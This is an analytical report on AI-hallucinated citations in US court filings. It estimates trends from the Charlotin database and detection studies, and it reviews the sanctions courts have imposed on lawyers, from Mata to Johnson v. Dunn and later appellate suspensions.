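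If 175 decisions were also missing on November 23, all from the fourth quarter, that quarter's pace would be 5.4 a day instead of 2.2, slightly above the first quarter's 5.1. The apparent collapse in the autumn could therefore be just a backlog. The 19% drop between the first and third quarters is more believable because Charlotin has had longer to find those decisions, although the third-quarter figure will probably still rise a little.

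These quarterly figures cover all countries and all kinds of filer. Cases involving US lawyers probably flattened at the same time, since lawyers' share of the US entries has hardly changed, but there seems to be no published monthly series for US lawyers alone that would confirm this.

There is another delay between the filing of a brief and the court's decision. In *Mata* almost four months passed between the brief and the sanctions order, and that was fairly quick. *Fake Case Citations Land Two Attorneys in Hot Water Over AI Misuse* describes a Dallas appeals judge's order that a lawyer produce four cases cited in a brief from May 2024. The order made the news no earlier than 2025. A decision from the first quarter of 2026 may therefore concern a brief from the previous summer, written with the models of that time by a lawyer who had not yet heard of the latest sanctions. Testing whether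 a particular penalty or rule changed behaviour would require sorting the cases by filing date, but the quarterly counts appear to use the decision date.

### What has to happen before a case is counted

The earlier formula for the number of recorded cases had four factors. Two of them, the number of filings prepared with AI and the chance that a hallucination is noticed and recorded, each combine two separate things. Splitting them gives

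$$C = F \times a \times h \times u \times p \times w$$

where

- $F$ is the number of filings of all kinds,
- $a$ is the share drafted with AI,
- $h$ is the chance that an AI-drafted filing contains a fabrication before anybody checks it,
- $u$ is the share that nobody checks,
- $p$ is the detection probability,
- $w$ is the chance that a judge writes about the fabrication and Charlotin finds the decision.

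Sanctions are meant to lower $u$. They may also lower $a$ if some lawyers stop using AI, and raise $p$ if lawyers start checking their opponents' citations. The evidence on the six factors is very uneven.

### The number of filings

The best evidence on $F$ is in Shah and Levy (2026). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* uses administrative records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases since 2005, leaving out cases brought by prisoners and organised mass litigation. For almost two decades, people without lawyers (pro se litigants) accounted for about 11% of these cases. Their share reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490.

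Several details make AI a plausible cause of the increase. It came almost entirely from plaintiffs without lawyers, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. Shah and Levy also split 86 types of case into two groups by how common self-representation was before AI. The pro se share rose sharply in the group where self-representation was already common, which includes civil rights and foreclosure, but barely changed in the group that includes patents and product liability, where a well-written complaint is a smaller part of the work. All but six states had more pro se cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, which is hard to explain by a change in one court's policy.

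Still, Shah and Levy do not claim to have identified a causal effect. Everyone got access to the same models at once, so there was no group without access to serve as a comparison. Shah and Levy can only compare the new figures with those from the long stable period before.

The number of cases also understates the number of documents. By the second quarter of 2025, a pro se case produced an average of 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Docket entries include judges' orders as well as the parties' papers, but more motions and responses would mean more places for a fabricated citation to appear.

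By contrast, the number of federal cases with lawyers stayed essentially flat, so growth in federal lawsuits can't explain the fifteenfold jump in US lawyer entries between 2024 and 2025. In state courts, which hear most American cases, new civil cases did rise from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Contract disputes drove that increase, and a researcher at the National Center for State Courts said that administrators did not know whether AI was behind it. The increase was 11%, far smaller than the growth in the database.

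The recorded cases are also very few compared with all litigation. In June 2026, UNC Law Library counted about 720 federal entries in the database since 2023. Based on Shah and Levy's figures, there were roughly 247,000 federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, so all the federal entries equal about 0.3% of one year's cases. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many, "all things considered". This fairly describes the recorded cases, but the number that went unnoticed could be much larger.

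### How many filings use AI

Surveys suggest that most lawyers now use AI for something. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools on the job. In another survey, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But these figures are shares of people, so an associate who uses a chatbot once to tidy up an email counts the same as one who drafts every brief with it.

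Researchers have therefore tried to detect AI in the filings themselves. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. The share with AI-generated text rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% by early 2026.

A second study, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), looked for AI-like style in complaints without a commercial detector. It combined three measures:

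- how much the length of sentences varies, since AI prose tends to be more even;
- how often words appear that AI models are known to overuse;
- how varied the vocabulary is within a moving stretch of text, since AI prose tends to repeat itself less.

Cohen-Sasson set the threshold for flagging a complaint using complaints from before AI. The net increase in flagged complaints over that baseline was 9.8%. It was 13.9% excluding complaints on standard forms, perhaps because forms leave less room for prose style. Cohen-Sasson treats this as a proxy for visible AI drafting and does not try to prove that any particular person used AI.

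Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to Shah and Levy's use of an AI detector. Research has found that detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers, and many pro se litigants may be non-native speakers. In one study, paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Detectors are also less accurate on documents that mix human and machine writing, as many court filings presumably do.

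False alarms seem to be a minor problem here. If the detector often mistook ordinary litigants' writing for AI, it should have flagged many more than one of the 800 older complaints. Missed cases are much harder to rule out, so the true share in 2026 could be well above 18%.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports that a single detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. To deal with this, the researchers took filings almost certainly prepared with AI from the Charlotin database, then estimated how many new filings resembled those more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. By this measure, the AI-assisted share in Santa Clara rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. This could be an underestimate, because careful AI-assisted work may look less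 like the database's filings, which contain hallucinations.

All three studies found that AI drafting has grown a great deal since 2022, but their estimates of its level differ widely. All three examined complaints, which describe what happened and often cite few cases. Fabricated authorities cause more harm in briefs and motions, where lawyers may use AI quite differently.

### Errors in the tools

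The most often quoted figures for $h$ are error rates per question. Besides the 17% to 33% for specialised legal research tools, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. Both figures come from older products, but in a comparison that Demir cites, GPT-5.1 produced hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Demir also tested what models do when the right authority is not available. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and the model had to choose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six general models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly small, cheap models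 on low reasoning settings, and the strongest current models might well do better. But the test resembles a common situation in which a lawyer wants support for an argument that no case supports.

The chance that a brief contains a fabrication differs from these rates because it also depends on how many citations the brief has. If each citation has a 2% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a brief with 20 citations has a 33% chance of containing at least one invented citation. A tool can therefore seem very reliable to a lawyer who tests it on a few questions, yet put a fabricated citation in about one in three briefs of that length.

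Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the recent fall in his numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the lack of a consistent decline across eight generations of ChatGPT, but both could be right. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.1, including one that Demir tested, and lawyers may have moved to products that look up citations before giving them.

The errors also seem to be changing in kind. In October 2026, Demir counted 933 matters, out of 2,203 in the database, in which someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. In February, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If models now invent fewer cases but misdescribe real ones as often as before, the count could fall without lawyers checking any more than they did.

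### Checking, detection and what judges write down

There is hardly any direct evidence on $u$, the factor that matters most. Surveys that ask whether lawyers use AI do not measure whether they open the cases it cites, and lawyers who skip this step have an obvious reason not to admit it. Admissions come mostly from lawyers and litigants who have already been caught. Demir mentions one from October 2026, when a person who had written several federal filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. This admission shows that people do use specialised tools without checking the output, but not how often.

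The detection probability is also unknown, though it has probably risen for wholly invented cases. After three years of headlines, judges and opposing lawyers know what to look for, and they have better tools. Hicks describes free tools that check citations against court records, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors that the researchers planted in excerpts from briefs. But its F1 score of 55.0% implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false, so a person still has to check everything it flags. False quotations and misused cases are harder to spot, so a shift towards them would lower the detection probability again.

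Judges may write little about a fabrication even when everybody has noticed it. In a bankruptcy appeal described in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, a dissenting Seventh Circuit judge complained of "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and wanted sanctions. The majority only reminded the lawyer to exercise care and diligence. Without the dissent, Charlotin might have found nothing about AI in the decision. Judges may also write less about fabricated citations as these become routine, or more if judges lose patience, and either shift would change the count even if lawyers behaved the same.

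### What a 2.25-fold rise could mean

The monthly number of US lawyer entries was about 2.25 times as high in 2026 as in 2025. To see what this could mean for lawyers' behaviour, suppose that the number of AI-drafted filings doubled between the two years and that the chance of a fabrication being noticed and recorded also doubled. With no change in behaviour or in the tools, the count would have risen fourfold. It rose only 2.25-fold, so the rate of unchecked fabrication per AI-drafted filing must have changed by a factor of

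$$\frac{2.25}{2 \times 2} = 0.5625,$$

a fall of 44%. Other assumptions, all of them invented, lead to the opposite conclusion.

| Growth in AI-drafted filings | Growth in the chance of being noticed and recorded | Change in unchecked fabrications per AI-drafted filing |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2-fold | 44% fall |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | no change |
| 1.2-fold | none | 88% rise |

Each of these assumptions could be true. Summer associates' use of AI grew only 1.2-fold between the two surveys, but many who already used it may have started using it for far more of their work.

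Even the favourable row would not show that sanctions work. The rate that falls by 44% is $h \times u$, and better models may have lowered $h$. If $h$ had stayed constant, the fall would have to come from more checking. Sanctions could have prompted that, but so could warnings in the software, firm policies and experience with the tools.

The trend since 2023 looks less favourable, though the evidence for it is weak. US lawyer entries have grown more than a hundredfold, from four in all of 2023 to 39 a month, while the share of complaints with detectable AI text has grown about eighteenfold. Taken literally, these figures mean that an AI-drafted filing is now about six times as likely to end up in the database. But the 2023 figure is only four cases, and some of the complaints were not written by lawyers. Charlotin also did not start collecting until 2025, so better recording could easily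 account for most of the difference.

### Lawyers compared with people who have no licence

One way to account for the unknown factors is to compare lawyers with a group that uses similar tools in the same courts but faces a weaker threat of sanctions. Pro se litigants are the obvious choice because they have no professional licence to lose. Courts do penalise them in other ways, and an early American entry in the database records a dismissal and an order to pay the other side's fees. If the threat of professional discipline were making lawyers more careful over time, the number of entries for lawyers should grow more slowly than the number for pro se litigants, provided everything else changed equally for both groups.

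Lawyers' entries have grown only slightly more slowly than everybody else's. In the Charlotin database, lawyers made up about 40% of US entries in 2025 and 38% in 2026 up to July, which means that their entries grew about 8% less. In Vaquill's October figures, lawyers' share for all years together is 39%. With some 500 US entries in 2025, chance could easily move the share by two percentage points. So there is little sign here that discipline adds much to the deterrent effect of the penalties that both groups face.

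The comparison cannot prove it, though, for several reasons. First, lawyers could lose their licences in both 2025 and 2026. If fear of discipline had halved their rate of unchecked filing throughout, their share of entries would be just as steady. A stable share is evidence only against the idea that discipline deterred noticeably more in 2026 than in 2025.

The number of AI-drafted filings may also have grown at different speeds in the two groups. Pro se cases in federal court rose by 32% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, while represented cases stayed flat. If AI drafting had spread equally within both groups, lawyers' entries should have grown more slowly for that reason alone, which makes their record look slightly worse. If instead AI-drafted filings tripled among lawyers and only doubled among pro se litigants, while recorded entries grew equally, lawyers' entries per AI-drafted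 filing would have fallen by a third relative to those of pro se litigants. Nobody has the figures to tell which happened.

Courts also treat the two groups differently. Shah and Levy note that judges must read pro se filings charitably and often overlook technical defects. A judge might ignore a fake citation from a tenant fighting a foreclosure but write at length about the same citation from a law firm. This difference matters only if it changed over time, and judges' patience may have changed more for one group than for the other. Lawyers are also more likely to have paid research tools, which may have improved at a different pace from free chatbots.

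Publishing the 2026 quarterly counts separately for each group would make the comparison more informative. Better general models should lower both counts, but discipline should lower only the lawyers'.

### Better counts

Oliver Roberts has proposed requiring courts to report AI-related sanctions to the Administrative Office of the Courts to provide better data on how common the problem is, according to a summary in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). The counts would then no longer depend on one researcher's searches and on what happens to be published. If the reports included the filing date, the type of filer and the tool, they would also allow comparisons that the database can't currently support. For most of its US lawyer entries, the database lists the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

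A register of sanctions would omit the cases in the Charlotin database in which a judge only issued a warning. It also wouldn't show how many fabrications went unnoticed or how many filings used AI. To estimate those numbers, researchers would have to draw a random sample of briefs, check every citation, and compare the results with briefs from before 2022. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) took a similar approach, tracking non-existent references across 2.5 million scientific papers.

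## What punishments courts have imposed

The heaviest penalty for fabricated citations has grown from $5,000 in *Mata* to more than $110,000, and several courts have suspended lawyers. But most recorded cases involving American lawyers show no payment, and the share of US cases that lead to a payment may have fallen in 2026. If Nagin is right that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, imposing penalties more consistently may deter more than increasing their size.

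### How often and how fast courts punish

In October 2026, Vaquill (2026) found a monetary amount in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in the Charlotin database, and a professional sanction in 116. Some entries presumably have both, so between 27% and 47% have at least one. The median amount was $3,000, and 69 of the 158 were $5,000 or more. The amounts include both fines payable to the court and awards of the other side's legal fees, which are often much larger.

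*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives yearly figures for all US entries, including those for people without lawyers.

| | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| US cases | 524 | 668 |
| Cases with a money sanction | 97 (18.5%) | 58 (8.7%) |
| Cases with a disciplinary referral | 59 (11.3%) | 21 (3.1%) |
| Lawyers' share of the cases | 39.7% | 38.3% |

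In these figures, the rate of money sanctions halved and the rate of disciplinary referrals fell by nearly three-quarters, which suggests the opposite of Langham's view that courts are losing patience and giving fewer warnings. The sums didn't change much. In both years the largest group of money sanctions was between $1,000 and $5,000, and about 4% exceeded $50,000.

The change in pro se litigants' share of cases explains almost none of the fall. These litigants pull the overall rate down because they often have little money and judges tend to be gentler with them, but their share changed little between 2025 and 2026. If only lawyers had ever paid, and had paid as often in 2026 as in 2025, the change in share would have lowered the overall rate from 18.5% to 17.9%. Judges may also have become more lenient towards pro se litigants in particular. Langham does not split the money sanctions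 by type of filer, so her figures cannot rule that out.

Pending cases probably explain more of the fall. The database can list a case when a judge orders a lawyer to explain a citation, months before any penalty. To match the 2025 rate, another 66 of the 2026 cases would have to end in a payment. Even if half of all pending cases did so, about 132 cases, a fifth of the year's total, would have had to be pending in July, which is possible but a lot. Charlotin may also have become better at finding minor decisions in which a judge only gave a warning, which would lower the rate even if judges were no more lenient. Counting only the decisions from early 2026, once those cases have finished, would show how much of the fall is real.

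Even if the fall is real, it does not mean that lawyers now run less risk when they cite a fabricated case, because they are probably more likely to be caught.

Punishment can be slow, and a lawyer could file many more briefs before it comes. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a selection of 19 American matters, includes *Doiban*, an Oregon appeal in which opposing counsel flagged invented cases in April 2025. The lawyer ignored the point in his reply brief and addressed it only when judges questioned him in November. The court fined him $10,000 in March 2026, 11 months after the warning.

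### Fifty rulings under Rule 11

Judges usually punish lawyers whose cases reach a formal ruling on sanctions. Rodriguez collected 50 federal rulings, from *Mata* in June 2023 to November 2025, on whether a lawyer's use of hallucinated material broke Rule 11. Judges imposed a Rule 11 sanction in 43 of them and punished the lawyers under another power in two more, which makes the rate of punishment 90%. The survey leaves out pending cases and cases that ended with a warning, so the chance of punishment after a judge notices a fake citation is much lower.

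Among rulings that imposed fines, the median total per ruling was $2,000. The comparison below splits Rodriguez's list at July 2025, when courts issued some of the best-known harsh orders.

| | June 2023 to June 2025 | July to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings with a Rule 11 sanction | 15 | 28 |
| Median total fine, where there was one | $2,250 | $1,500 |
| Rulings that awarded the other side's fees or costs | 1 | 9 |

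Ordinary fines did not rise, but judges began to make lawyers pay for the work they had caused their opponents. The known awards ran from $1,485 to $85,567.75, and most exceeded the largest individual fine or came close to it. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because in May 2025 a special master in *Lacey v. State Farm* ordered two firms to pay $31,100 under other powers. Still, a lawyer can't easily predict a fee award, because it depends on the opponent's hours and rates.

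Rodriguez complains that judges are inconsistent, and his list supports this. In five of the rulings, the lawyers had cited three non-existent cases. Two of the judges imposed no sanction, one ordered a $500 fine, and two ordered fines of $1,000. One of the $1,000 fines came with compulsory training and a disciplinary referral. The lawyers' explanations differed, so the different outcomes may have been fair, but a lawyer who read all five rulings would struggle to tell what penalty to expect for citing three fake cases.

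Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions regime has failed to deter, mainly because cases keep increasing. The timing of the rulings weakens that conclusion, as do the problems with using case counts in this way. Only seven of the 50 rulings date from before 2025, and only four of those imposed a Rule 11 sanction. Lawyers who filed fabricated citations in early 2025 had seen much publicity about *Mata* but very few other federal sanctions. In 2025, judges punished the lawyers in 41 of 43 rulings. The surge of cases that year is therefore mostly evidence about the earlier period, when sanctions were rare and judges who considered them often decided against them. It provides little evidence on whether the tougher practice of late 2025 works. Testing that would require looking at briefs filed in 2026, and the database's slower growth that year is at least compatible with some effect.

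### Heavier orders since July 2025

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal case about Alabama's prisons, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow added citations from ChatGPT to two routine motions without checking them. Firm policy required approval and full checks. Five of the citations were false. One colleague signed the motions and another allowed his name to appear on them, and neither looked up the cases.

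In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco removed three Butler Snow lawyers from a case over five hallucinated cases, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She did not fine them, but she required them to send her order to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the judges in all their pending cases. She had reviewed earlier sanctions, most of them between $500 and $5,000, and reasoned that if fines and public embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many cases to cite. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* quotes her demand for "substantially greater accountability" than the usual reprimands and modest fines.

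The three were experienced lawyers with good research databases, and their firm had warned them repeatedly about AI, so ignorance can hardly explain what happened. But *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) reports that the firm then reviewed 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications, so the existing safeguards may have worked almost every time. Manasco did not sanction the firm because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent misuse. That decision rewards firms for having a policy but gives them less reason to make sure every lawyer follows it.

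Six days before *Johnson*, a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida punished a lawyer who kept filing fabricated material after several warnings. *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Johansson* (2025) describes how the lawyer used ChatGPT in eight related cases and left the checking to a paralegal. After an opponent pointed out false citations on April 25, he filed five more papers in that court with fabricated cases or quotations, the last of which was his response to the judge's order to explain himself. He blamed time pressure for one of the five, although he had filed it 13 days early.

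The judge found repeated bad faith that "must be deterred". He dismissed four lawsuits and referred the lawyer to the bar. He also ordered the lawyer to pay his opponents' fees and to attach the sanctions order to every complaint he filed in the district for two years. The sanctions came 12 weeks after the first warning, which is fast for a court but was too slow to prevent the five further filings. Collecting the money took longer. In November 2025, two defendants asked the court to make the lawyer pay $36,663 in fees because he had missed a 90-day deadline, according to Law360's *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Knecht* (2025).

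The largest American sum in the database by October 2026 was $110,204.38, from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. Vaquill reports that three briefs cited 15 non-existent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real authorities. When the problem came out, a lawyer deleted the fakes but left the legal claims they had supported. The judge called this a "coverup", struck the briefs and dismissed the claims for good. The fine was $15,500, at $500 per fake case and $1,000 per fake quotation, and the rest of the sum covered the other side's fees.

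Fixed prices of this kind make fines more predictable. In *Doiban*, the Oregon appeal court's own formula produced a minimum of $16,500 for 15 fake cases and nine fake quotations, the same as under the *Couvrette* prices. The court capped the fine at $10,000, partly because of the lawyer's explanation and the new procedures he had adopted. A published price list may also encourage lawyers to treat the fine as a fee, as the Haifa parents seem to have done. This seems unlikely in *Couvrette*, where the other consequences were much worse than the fine.

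Several appeals courts imposed harsher penalties in 2026. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, two lawyers filed more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact, then refused to answer the Sixth Circuit's questions and called its order void. In March the court fined each of them $15,000 and ordered them to pay double costs and their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal, explaining that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". One of the two refused to cooperate even though he was already serving a five-year suspension from a federal trial court for lying to it.

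The Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* in June. Law graduates without licences had written the legal arguments in immigration briefs, and the lawyers responsible for the briefs did not check the citations. The lawyers called the errors typographical. One of them told the judges three times that AI had not been used, then said it was possible. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. For two years, the firm must also certify its use of AI and its citation checks. The court tied the discipline to a "repeated failure of candor", so a lawyer could read the case as a warning about lying rather than about failing to check citations.

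*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided in Mississippi a few days later, comes closer to punishing carelessness alone. Lawyers on both sides of a legal-fee dispute had cited hallucinated cases. The judge blamed "blindly relying on technology", fined two out-of-state lawyers $2,500 and $3,500, and barred them from the district for two years. Two local lawyers had neither written nor read the filings that carried their names. They each paid $1,000, and the judge removed them from the case.

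Some more recent discipline has been harsher still, notably Arleesha Wilson's indefinite suspension in Ohio, though that also punished other violations. But penalties have not climbed steadily from fines to suspensions. Colorado suspended a lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, in November 2023, five months after *Mata*. He learned before a hearing that the cases he had cited were false, said nothing, and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. Courts also still impose small fines. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements.

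### When the judge starts the process

Judges began the sanctions process themselves in all 50 of the rulings Rodriguez reviewed, although in one the opponent had also asked for sanctions. Appeals courts disagree about whether carelessness is enough for sanctions when a judge begins the process, so the disagreement affects nearly every lawyer caught with a fabricated citation in federal court.

The stricter tests, including the Second Circuit's bad-faith test, go back to a remark by the committee that revised Rule 11 in 1993. The committee expected that judges would ordinarily issue show-cause orders only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". The Second Circuit relied on this remark in a 2003 trademark case in which lawyers had let their client submit a false statement. The majority argued that because a lawyer facing a judge's order does not get 21 days to withdraw the filing, fear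 of punishment for an honest mistake might stop lawyers from making legitimate arguments. Judge Underhill dissented. He read the remark as a prediction of when judges would act, not as a limit on their power, and pointed out that the drafters had abandoned the bad-faith test in 1983.

The majority's worry makes sense for novel legal theories, which one judge may find unreasonable and another persuasive, but much less sense for invented cases, because no legitimate argument depends on them.

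Under the test, the judge in *United States v. Cohen* felt "compelled to conclude" that he could not sanction Cohen's lawyer, because he accepted that the lawyer had honestly trusted a respected colleague's research. Another New York judge later followed *Cohen* in a matter involving three more fake cases, and a Virginia judge found it instructive when he declined to punish a lawyer. In Rodriguez's list, judges in the Second Circuit imposed no sanction in two of eight rulings, compared with three of 42 elsewhere. The difference is in the expected direction, but eight rulings are far too few to rely on.

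Elsewhere the standard is not always clear. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Eleventh Circuit has not explained whether "akin to contempt" requires subjective bad faith. Judges can also avoid having to find subjective bad faith by describing extreme carelessness as equivalent to it. Judge Manasco did so in *Johnson*, where she had to use her inherent power because Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence.

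Jessica Gunder argued in 2024 that Rule 11 fits AI fabrications badly, partly because of this gap. She also cited the procedural hurdles for judges who act without a motion and the 21-day grace period. Later cases have confirmed parts of her argument. *Johnson* fell into the gap she described, and *Cohen* shows that the hurdles can protect a careless lawyer, although the hurdles stopped few of the judges in Rodriguez's survey. The effect of the grace period is harder to judge, because there may be no ruling to count if a lawyer withdraws a false brief within 21 days. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer who avoids a sanction this way and then files another unchecked brief, but nobody knows how often this happens.

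### Lighter penalties for lawyers who own up

Many of the heaviest orders punish what lawyers did after somebody found the error. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) studied this by reviewing 100 of the most recent resolved cases involving American lawyers in the Charlotin database. A stricter sample included only those with a meaningful link to AI, a final outcome and enough information about the lawyer's response.

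The seriousness of the original error mattered a great deal, and nearly every highly serious error led to serious consequences. Such consequences were also much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others, repeated the misconduct or added new errors, and much less common when they promptly admitted the problem.

This association may exaggerate the benefit of honesty, because a lawyer with one wrong citation can confess more comfortably than a lawyer with 20. But judges do say that candour affects the penalty. In *Fletcher* the lawyer's first response did not mention AI, and the court wrote that it would likely have imposed lesser sanctions if she had accepted responsibility. The Ninth Circuit said in *Lnu* that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the brief.

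Penalties for lying do little to make a lawyer check the next brief. Few lawyers who skip a check plan to deceive a judge about it later. If they consider penalties at all, they probably think of the one for an honest mistake, which may be a $1,000 fine or a warning. Longer suspensions for lawyers who lie do not change that penalty, and large reductions for those who confess lower it. So the present pattern of punishment probably deters concealment more than carelessness.

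Even the effect of sanctions on concealment is uncertain. *Mata* made the importance of candour clear in 2023, but in 2026 lawyers were still denying that they had used AI or evading questions about it. Some may have panicked, and others may have hoped the court would believe them.

Courts still have good reasons to reward a quick confession. It saves the opponent from hunting for non-existent cases and lowers the risk that a judge will rely on one. Courts can reward confession while still penalizing carelessness. In *United States v. Farris*, a criminal appeal, a court-appointed lawyer filed three invented quotations and misstated two real cases. The Sixth Circuit gave him credit for his prompt and candid response, but it refused to pay him for any of his work on the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

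### The case against harsh penalties

Artigliere and Hamilton, a retired Florida judge and a law professor, think the court in *Johnson* went too far. Two of the three lawyers did not know their colleague had used ChatGPT. All three admitted responsibility, the motions described the underlying law correctly, and the opponent lost little beyond the time needed to find the errors. The order could still damage the lawyers' careers. Artigliere and Hamilton also worry that such penalties will scare lawyers away from useful tools, and they doubt that a few hundred cases among millions of filings amount to a crisis.

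The article compares *Johnson* with two milder decisions from the same year. In *In re Martin*, a bankruptcy judge fined two lawyers $5,500 and ordered them to attend AI training. In *Lacey*, the special master questioned two citations, and the lawyers submitted a revised brief that still contained AI errors. He made the firms pay but declined to punish any individual because he found their apologies sincere. The article also quotes a Texas federal judge, Xavier Rodriguez, who sees "an overreaction by a lot of judges" and compares an AI error with one by a first-year lawyer.

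Artigliere and Hamilton propose that judges rate each case as high, medium or low on four points:

- the harm to the case and the legal system;
- how culpable each lawyer was;
- how quickly and honestly the lawyer put things right;
- what deterrence requires, including whether the error was part of a pattern and whether a narrower remedy would do.

Low and medium scores would lead to a corrected filing, payment of fees, a written warning or training. Only high scores would allow removal from a case, suspension or referral to the bar. Scoring would probably make judges explain their choices more clearly, but it might not make the punishments much more consistent, since two judges could easily disagree about whether a lawyer's failure to check was medium or high.

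Manasco had already rejected the argument that lawyers who cited fake cases deserved leniency if they got the law right. She called getting it right pure luck, and said a lighter penalty for it would make unverified AI more tempting to lawyers already confident of their conclusion. She seems right as far as deterrence is concerned. Lawyers decide whether to check the output before they know if it is harmless, so a penalty based on the eventual harm is a poor measure of how careful they should have been. Harm is a better basis for compensating the opponent.

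Her claim that small fines had failed is weaker. Federal judges in Indiana and Washington State have said much the same, and so did the Sixth Circuit in *Whiting*. But judges see the lawyers whom the threat of a fine did not deter, and have no reason to notice one who read about *Mata* and checked every citation. Their experience shows that modest fines do not deter everybody, which is true of every penalty, but it doesn't show whether a two-year ban would deter many more lawyers.

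Artigliere and Hamilton have no better evidence that milder penalties would be enough. Their strongest point is that fear of an AI scandal could not have influenced the lawyers who did not know AI was involved. But even in their case, a duty to open every cited case before signing would have exposed the five false citations, whoever had supplied them.

Harsh orders can also hurt clients. The special master in *Lacey* denied the plaintiff the evidence she wanted, although he recognised that she was not at fault, because he thought lawyers would avoid undisclosed AI use if it could lose them a motion. He may be right, since a lawyer might fear losing a client's case more than paying $2,000, but the client then bears part of a punishment meant to deter other lawyers.

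## Who files unchecked AI output, and who does it again

Whether penalties deter lawyers from filing unchecked AI output depends partly on who files it and why. Most lawyers in the recorded American cases work alone or in small firms. Their explanations include ignorance and a lost internet connection. Some filed more fabricated citations after a judge had caught them.

### Mostly solo lawyers and small firms

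In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a court or an opponent blamed a lawyer's errors on AI, or suspected it. She took the cases from the Charlotin database, left out people who represented themselves, and read the orders to see which side and which firm had filed the errors. The database doesn't record firm size, so she looked it up separately and sometimes had to guess that a lawyer without a website worked alone.

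Of the 129 practices involved in the cases, 90% had no more than 25 lawyers. This doesn't by itself show that small firms are more likely to file unchecked AI output, because most American lawyers in private practice work in small firms. The American Bar Foundation's *Lawyer Statistical Report* gives a rough basis for comparison, although its figures are for 2005 and larger firms may have grown since.

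| Size of practice | Share of practices in Pfefferkorn's cases | Share of lawyers in private practice, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 50.4% | about half |
| Small firm (up to 25 lawyers in Pfefferkorn's data, up to 20 in the 2005 data) | 39.5% | about a quarter |
| Larger firm | 8.5% | about a quarter |

Solo lawyers turn up about as often as one would expect from their numbers, small firms more often, and larger firms much less often. But Pfefferkorn counted practices and the Foundation counted lawyers, and neither counted briefs. Many lawyers in large firms negotiate deals and never go to court, so the gap per brief could be smaller than the gap in the table.

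Large firms may also be better at keeping their errors out of the database. They can afford to pay the other side's costs at once, which gives the opponent less reason to press for a ruling. But their opponents are often large firms too, with enough staff to check every citation. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Plaintiffs' lawyers filed the errors in 64 of the 114 cases and defendants' lawyers in 35. The other 15 cases, such as bankruptcies, did not fit either label. Ordinary lawsuits have lawyers on both sides, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if both sides were equally careless. One possible reason is that American lawyers for injured plaintiffs often take a share of the winnings instead of an hourly fee, so nobody pays them for an hour of checking. Another is that plaintiffs' lawyers tend to work in smaller practices. Pfefferkorn reports firm size and side separately,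 so her figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Only 34 of the cases named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI products in six and Anthropic's Claude in five. The pattern was similar a year later, when Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of 587 entries. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. These counts do not show which tool is riskier, because nobody knows how many lawyers used each one without trouble. Lawyers may also be more willing to name a respectable legal product than a free chatbot.

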